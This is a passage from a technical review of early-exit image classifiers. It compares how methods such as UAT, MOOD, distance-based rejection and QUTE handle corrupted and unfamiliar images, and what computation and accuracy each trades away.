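Bajpai and Hanawal try to correct for overconfidence before the bandit learns from it. Their method, UAT, multiplies each exit's confidence by a reliability score between 0 and 1. For exit $i$, with confidence $C_i$ and reliability $g_i$, the image stops if $C_i\,g_i$ reaches the current threshold. The reward is

$$r = C_i\,g_i - \lambda i$$

where $\lambda$ is a small charge for each layer used. UAT chooses among ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1 with the same upper-confidence-bound rule as AdaEE. With a threshold of 0.7, an image with a confidence of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.6 scores 0.54 and continues. If a later exit has a confidence of 0.88 and a reliability of 0.95, the score is 0.84 and the image stops there.

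A single linear layer computes the reliability score. Bajpai and Hanawal train it together with the exits on labelled data, using a loss that penalizes a high score when the exit's prediction is poor. An extra term prevents the layer from avoiding this penalty by scoring every prediction as unreliable.

They interpret the product $C_i\,g_i$ as the probability that the prediction is correct, but this counts the same uncertainty twice. Their derivation multiplies the probability that the network outputs a label by the probability that this label is right, but a network that always outputs its top class does so with probability 1, whatever its confidence. If predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, a perfect reliability score for them is 0.8, and the product is only 0.64. The product can still rank predictions usefully, but a threshold of 0.8 on it does not mean 80% accuracy.

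Distribution shift is a more serious problem. The reliability layer is trained before deployment and then stays fixed, so only the threshold adapts. The layer's only inputs are the class probabilities and the exit's position, so a sharp image and a foggy one with the same probabilities at the same exit get the same score, even if such predictions are right 90% of the time on sharp images and 60% in fog. The bandit's reward contains the same error, so more images will not correct it.

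Given enough images, UAT's error rate provably exceeds that of the best threshold by at most a chosen amount $\varepsilon$, with high probability. The proof assumes that the reliability score closely approximates the true chance of being correct, and corruption can change how well it does so. Unlike the risk control of Jazbec and colleagues, UAT does not need calibration images from the new conditions, but its guarantee depends on this assumption instead.

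Even without added noise, UAT missed a strict target. On a conversation summarisation test with $\varepsilon$ set to 1%, it performed 1.5% worse than the full model. It met looser targets of 5% and 10%, with losses of 2.3% and 3.1%. Jazbec's method lost 4.2% at the strictest setting.

### UAT on noisy images

Bajpai and Hanawal tested UAT on image captioning, not classification, in the experiment described earlier. The model, BLIP-2, had been trained only on clean photographs. The table shows its BLEU-4 scores and its speed relative to the full model.

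| Noise ($\sigma$) | Full model | Risk control (Jazbec) | UAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 42.5 at 1.38× | 43.3 at 1.72× |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 39.6 at 1.47× | 41.3 at 1.70× |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 36.0 at 1.54× | 38.2 at 1.77× |
| 1.0 | 36.4 | 32.7 at 1.68× | 35.0 at 1.81× |

UAT is both faster and closer to the full model at every noise level. Its lead over risk control grows from 0.8 points on clean photographs to 2.3 under the strongest noise. At that noise level, BEEM, which combines the predictions of several exits, ran at almost the same speed as UAT (1.82×) but scored only 30.6.

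The contribution of threshold adaptation to this advantage is less clear. On photographs without added noise, Bajpai and Hanawal also ran their bandit with confidence alone in the reward instead of the product. This version scored 39.2, compared with 43.3 for the full reward, at the same speed of 1.79×. The reliability score therefore accounts for about 4 points before any shift occurs. Testing the reliability score with a fixed threshold on the noisy photographs would show what adaptation adds.

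The earlier noise measurements from *I-SplitEE* illustrate how hard it is to adapt an image classifier's threshold without labels. Noise doubled the accuracy lost by exiting early but barely changed the compute saved, so a system that monitored only its average compute would have had almost no sign that its early exits were getting worse.

Occasional full runs could provide that sign. If such a network saved 38% of the compute and then ran one image in 20 to the end regardless of confidence, it would still save about 36%. Comparing the early and final labels on those images would show when the exits began to disagree more often with the final classifier, including on images where they were confident, but it would miss mistakes that both make.

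## Detecting and rejecting unfamiliar images at an early exit

All the remedies so far try to improve the network's labels. For an image of an unknown class, none of the labels the network can assign is correct, so the network should reject the image, preferably before doing much computation.

Ordinary exit rules cannot reject unfamiliar images. If the confidence scores are sensible, an image from an unknown class scores low at every exit, so it runs through all the layers, which wastes computation. In the earlier three-exit network, clean images use 48% of the full compute on average. If one image in ten belongs to an unknown class and runs to the end, the average rises to 53%. Rejecting those images at the first exit would lower it to 46%.

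A system that rejects unfamiliar images needs a score for how familiar each image looks. The usual measure of how well such a score works is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random image of a known class gets a higher familiarity score than a random image of an unknown class. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of unknown images the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones.

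### Choosing the exit from the image's complexity

Some unknown images are easy to recognise as such. A grey handwritten digit differs from colour photographs of animals in ways that the first layers can already detect. Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, in *MOOD* (2021), use this to choose an exit before the network runs. They compress the image as a PNG file, which loses no detail, and count the bits, $L(x)$. With $k$ exits, and with $L_{\max}$ as the largest count among images of the known classes, the exit is

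$$I(x) = \min\left(\left\lceil k\,\frac{L(x)}{L_{\max}}\right\rceil,\ k\right)$$

With five exits, an image that needs 35% of the maximum number of bits goes to exit 2, and one that needs 90% goes to exit 5. The network runs only as far as the chosen exit, where it rejects or classifies the image. Lin and colleagues do not use confidence to choose the exit because the network is trained without unknown images, and its deeper, more confident exits are not always better at detecting them.

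To decide whether to reject, they use the class scores $z_{k,c}$ before the softmax:

$$S_k(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_{k,c}} - \text{average of the same quantity over known images at exit } k$$

The first term is the negative of what they call the energy. It is high when at least one class has a high score. For example, scores of 8, 1 and 0 give 8.0, while three scores of 1 give 2.1. They subtract each exit's average because the typical value differs between exits. If known images average 6 at exit 1 and 12 at exit 5, an image with a value of 9 looks familiar at exit 1 and unfamiliar at exit 5. After the subtraction, the same threshold can be used at every exit.

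Lin and colleagues trained one five-exit MSDNet on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, then tested both on ten other datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of rooms. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, their method raised the AUROC from 0.905, obtained with the unadjusted energy at the last exit, to 0.913 and lowered FPR95 from 33.6% to 28.1%. With CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 0.845 to 0.850. The method saved up to 71% of the computation on the simplest dataset. Lin and colleagues report an average saving of 22%, but the figure calculated from their operation counts is 24%.

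The table compares the method with always using the same exit, for the network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Exit used | Operations (millions) | AUROC | Unknown images accepted (FPR95) | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 0.777 | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 51.6 | 0.831 | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 68.9 | 0.847 | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| 4 | 88.4 | 0.853 | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 105.1 | 0.845 | 59.2% | 75.4% |
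| Chosen by complexity | 79.4 | 0.851 | 57.1% | 75.3% |

Always stopping at exit 3 would detect unknown images almost as well with 13% fewer operations, but accuracy on known classes would fall by one point. Much of the saving therefore comes from skipping the last exit, which a network with a fixed earlier exit also does. More than half of the unknown images still get a label under every option.

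The test sets also include STL10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. When CIFAR-10 is the known data, a detector therefore scores higher for rejecting some photographs of horses and ships that the network might have labelled correctly.

Lin and colleagues did not test corrupted images, but the complexity rule would probably tend to send blurred images to earlier exits, because blur removes fine detail and makes a PNG file smaller. A blurred photo of a cat could end up at exit 1, where the classifier is least accurate, even though it needs a deeper exit. Noisy images would probably go to later exits, because noise is hard to compress.

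### Rejecting images by distance

Dymond, Stein and Gunn, in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving*, keep the usual order of exits and add a way to reject an image at each one. At every exit, the network follows these steps:

1. If the entropy of the class probabilities is below a threshold $\lambda$, it outputs the label and stops.
2. Otherwise, it measures how far the image's features are from those of the 50th nearest training image. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\delta$, it rejects the image and stops.
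3. Otherwise, the image continues to the next exit.

An image that triggers neither test at any exit gets the final classifier's label. Unlike the nearest-neighbour exit rule described earlier, this method ignores the neighbours' predicted labels and uses only the distance.

The entropy test comes first, so an unknown image with a confident wrong label exits before the network measures any distance. This is a real risk, since photographs of textures produced many confident predictions at the first exit. Testing the distance first would catch some of these images, but every image would then need a neighbour search.

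Dymond and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four exits, including the final one, on CIFAR-10. The table shows how well the distance alone separates CIFAR-10 images from those in four other datasets, measured by AUROC.

| Exit | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | Textures | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
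| 4 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Exit 1 saves the most computation but is the worst at detecting unfamiliar images on all four datasets. CIFAR-100 is hard to detect early, probably because its photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. House numbers are easiest to detect at exit 2, so sending them deeper uses more computation and makes detection worse.

The best exit also depends on the training data. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, house numbers were easiest to detect at exit 3. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) therefore aims to detect each unknown image at the layer best suited to it. *When Less Compute Is More* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretrained outlier detectors, where using the best layer for each dataset improved average performance on real-world datasets by 5% to 7%. That gain requires knowing the best layer in advance,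 and an engineer usually cannot predict which unknown images will arrive.

### How much computation rejection saves

Dymond and colleagues measured the savings on an equal mix of known and unknown images by counting multiply-accumulate operations, which they call power. They set $\delta$ so that a chosen share of known validation images fell within it. The table shows the largest saving over a conventional early-exit network at any entropy threshold, with the largest change in accuracy at equal computation in brackets. The two maxima may occur at different thresholds.

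| Known images within the distance threshold | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Textures | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.8% (+8.6 points) | 10.2% (+13.9) | 8.4% (+10.7) | 7.6% (+11.9) |
| 95% | 14.8% (+9.0) | 24.4% (+7.2) | 18.5% (+9.1) | 19.6% (+8.2) |
| 90% | 22.7% (−0.8) | 31.4% (−4.8) | 25.3% (+0.9) | 27.7% (−1.8) |

The saving is up to 18% according to the paper's abstract and about 30% according to its conclusion. With the threshold that rejects few known images, the saving is only 5% to 10%. At the 90% threshold, part of the saving probably comes from rejecting images that the network could have classified.

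The even mix of known and unknown images is a design choice, and the computation saved depends heavily on it. If unknown images require about as much computation as known ones, and rejecting them saves 10% when they make up half of the input, it would save about 1% when they make up 5%.

The neighbour search also takes computation, and the paper does not specify whether its operation counts include the search. If an exit had 512 features, comparing one image with 50,000 training images would take about 26 million multiplications. That is roughly 5% of the computation in the full ResNet-18, so searches at two exits could cancel a 10% saving.

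Using several rejection tests in a row also increases the chance of rejecting a known image by mistake. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) proposes such a chain, in which the final classifier runs only if the image passes every earlier test. If four tests each accepted 99% of known images independently, 96% would pass all four. At 90% per test, 66% would. Real tests are unlikely to be independent, since an image that looks odd at one exit may also look odd at the next. The chain would therefore probably reject fewer known images than these figures suggest.

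### Detecting a drop in accuracy

The network may still correctly classify a corrupted image of a known class. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), in *QUTE*, therefore look for a fall in accuracy over many images instead of rejecting images one at a time. Their method is for microcontrollers too small to hold several networks.

QUTE adds several small classifiers to the end of the network and attaches early exits during training. Before each training batch, it copies weights from each early exit into the matching classifier at the end, so that the classifiers learn to make different predictions. After training, it removes the early exits. In use, every image runs through the whole network, and the output is the average of the remaining classifiers' predictions. Unlike the branch ensemble tested under blur, QUTE cannot stop early, so it saves time only relative to other ensembles. On one microcontroller,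 it was 31% faster than an ensemble of early exits and 47% faster than an ensemble of separate networks.

To detect corruption, the device averages its confidence over the last 100 images and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. An alarm is correct if accuracy over those images is at least three standard deviations below its mean on clean data. Ghanathe and Wilton summarise the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most alarms are correct and few drops in accuracy are missed. On CIFAR-10-C, this area rose from 0.30 at the lowest severity to 0.78 at the highest. For an ordinary network with temperature scaling, it rose from 0.30 to 0.61.

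In a separate test of ResNets of different depths, fog lowered average confidence by 30% in the smallest network and 11% in the largest. Gaussian noise lowered it by 7% in the smallest and 13% in the largest. Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that early exits are better at detecting fog and deeper layers are better at detecting noise. QUTE's confidence fell by 25% in fog and 20% in noise. The ResNet comparison uses separate networks, so it is only indirect evidence about exits within one network.

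An alarm can alert an engineer to a problem, such as a dirty lens, but it doesn't identify which of the last 100 labels are wrong. It also sounds only when confidence falls, so it would miss a drop in accuracy if the network's confidence stayed high.

### Spending computation on doubtful rejections

A system can also save computation when deciding which images to reject. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) describes a cascade of two whole networks that runs the second only on images whose uncertainty is close to the threshold for rejection. An ordinary cascade runs the second network on every uncertain image, which mostly wastes computation on images it would reject anyway.

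This window is set to cover about 20% of known images, so a pair of equal networks needs about 1.2 times as much computation as one. On ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 could classify 54.2% of images at a 5% error rate by abstaining on the rest. Running two networks on every image raised this to 57.5%, and the window-based cascade reached 57.0%.

Unknown images can slow the cascade. When they made up half of the test input, many probably fell inside the window and went on to the second network. Xia and Bouganis corrected this by resetting the window from the uncertainty scores of the mix of incoming images, which doesn't require labels. The window also worked between the exits of an MSDNet, but they tested this only for rejecting likely mistakes on ordinary ImageNet images.

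### The cost of rejecting a corrupted image

A detector that treats corruption as a sign of an unknown class can discard correct answers. Mehra's ordinary ResNet-56 classified 66.7% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly. If a detector rejected 400 of 1,000 of these images regardless of whether the network had classified them correctly, it would avoid 133 errors and discard 267 correct answers. On CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy was 42.2%, it would avoid 231 errors and discard 169 correct answers.

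Whether to reject an image depends on the chance that the network will eventually classify it correctly. Let $p$ be that probability. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a rejection costs $r$ and running the remaining layers costs $c$, all on the same scale. Continuing has an expected cost of $(1-p) + c$, so rejecting is better when

$$p < 1 + c - r$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $c = 0.05$, the network should reject an image when $p$ is below 0.65. For an unknown class, $p$ is zero. A foggy photograph of a bus might look just as unfamiliar and still have a $p$ of 0.8, in which case the network should continue. Distance to the training images does not measure $p$, so a distance threshold cannot reliably separate the two cases.

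Another drawback of rejecting an image at an early exit is that a later exit might have classified it correctly. Mehra and colleagues found that, for 80% of CIFAR-10-C images, at least one of the seven exits they tested gave the correct label. Rejecting one of these images before its first correct exit is much like underthinking, except that the network returns no label instead of a wrong one.

The risk is plausible because existing detectors do react to corruption. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that every detector it tested picked up the change in ImageNet-C images, although their classes were known. It distinguishes two standards for judging such a detector:

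- New-class detection counts every corrupted image of a known class as one to accept.
- Failure detection counts only the correctly classified ones as images to accept.

If a network mistakes a blurry dog for a cat, the first standard counts rejecting the image as an error, while the second counts it as a success. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) use the first standard, which credits networks for coping with blur but also penalises them for withholding a wrong label. For a camera in use, the second standard, failure detection, is closer to the decision that the formula describes.

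A detector that is good at recognising unknown classes can be less good at recognising wrong predictions. In Ghanathe and Wilton's tests with CIFAR-10, a specialised detector called G-ODIN had an AUROC of 0.95 for separating correctly classified images from images of house numbers, compared with 0.91 for QUTE. G-ODIN scored 0.83 and QUTE 0.86 for separating correct predictions from wrong ones on a mix of clean and corrupted images.

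Dymond and colleagues provide some evidence for using distance, though they tested adversarial changes rather than common corruptions. Across the four exits, distance barely separated lightly altered CIFAR-10 images from clean ones (AUROC of 0.57 to 0.63) but separated the most heavily altered ones well (0.88 to 0.96). The network's accuracy had collapsed on the most heavily altered images, so rejecting them would have lost few correct answers. If blur and noise behaved the same way, a distance threshold would keep most mildly corrupted images and reject those too corrupted to classify reliably. But adversarial changes are designed to fool the classifier, whereas fog may move an image's features just as far without changing the predicted label.

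A limited search in October 2026 found no early-exit study that uses a standard corruption benchmark to measure how many correct answers are lost when images are rejected early. QUTE's failure-detection test comes closest, but it does not reject images at an early exit, and its AUROC does not show how many correct answers a particular threshold would discard. *Know What You Don't Know* studies early-exit networks that can decline to answer, but the only corruption it tests is Gaussian blur.

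To measure the tradeoff directly, researchers could run Dymond's rule on CIFAR-10-C and then send every rejected image through the remaining layers. For each exit and corruption severity, they could count how many rejected images the network would have labeled correctly, and compare these lost correct answers with the errors avoided and the computation saved. Adding images of unknown classes in several proportions would show how common such images must be before early rejection is worthwhile.
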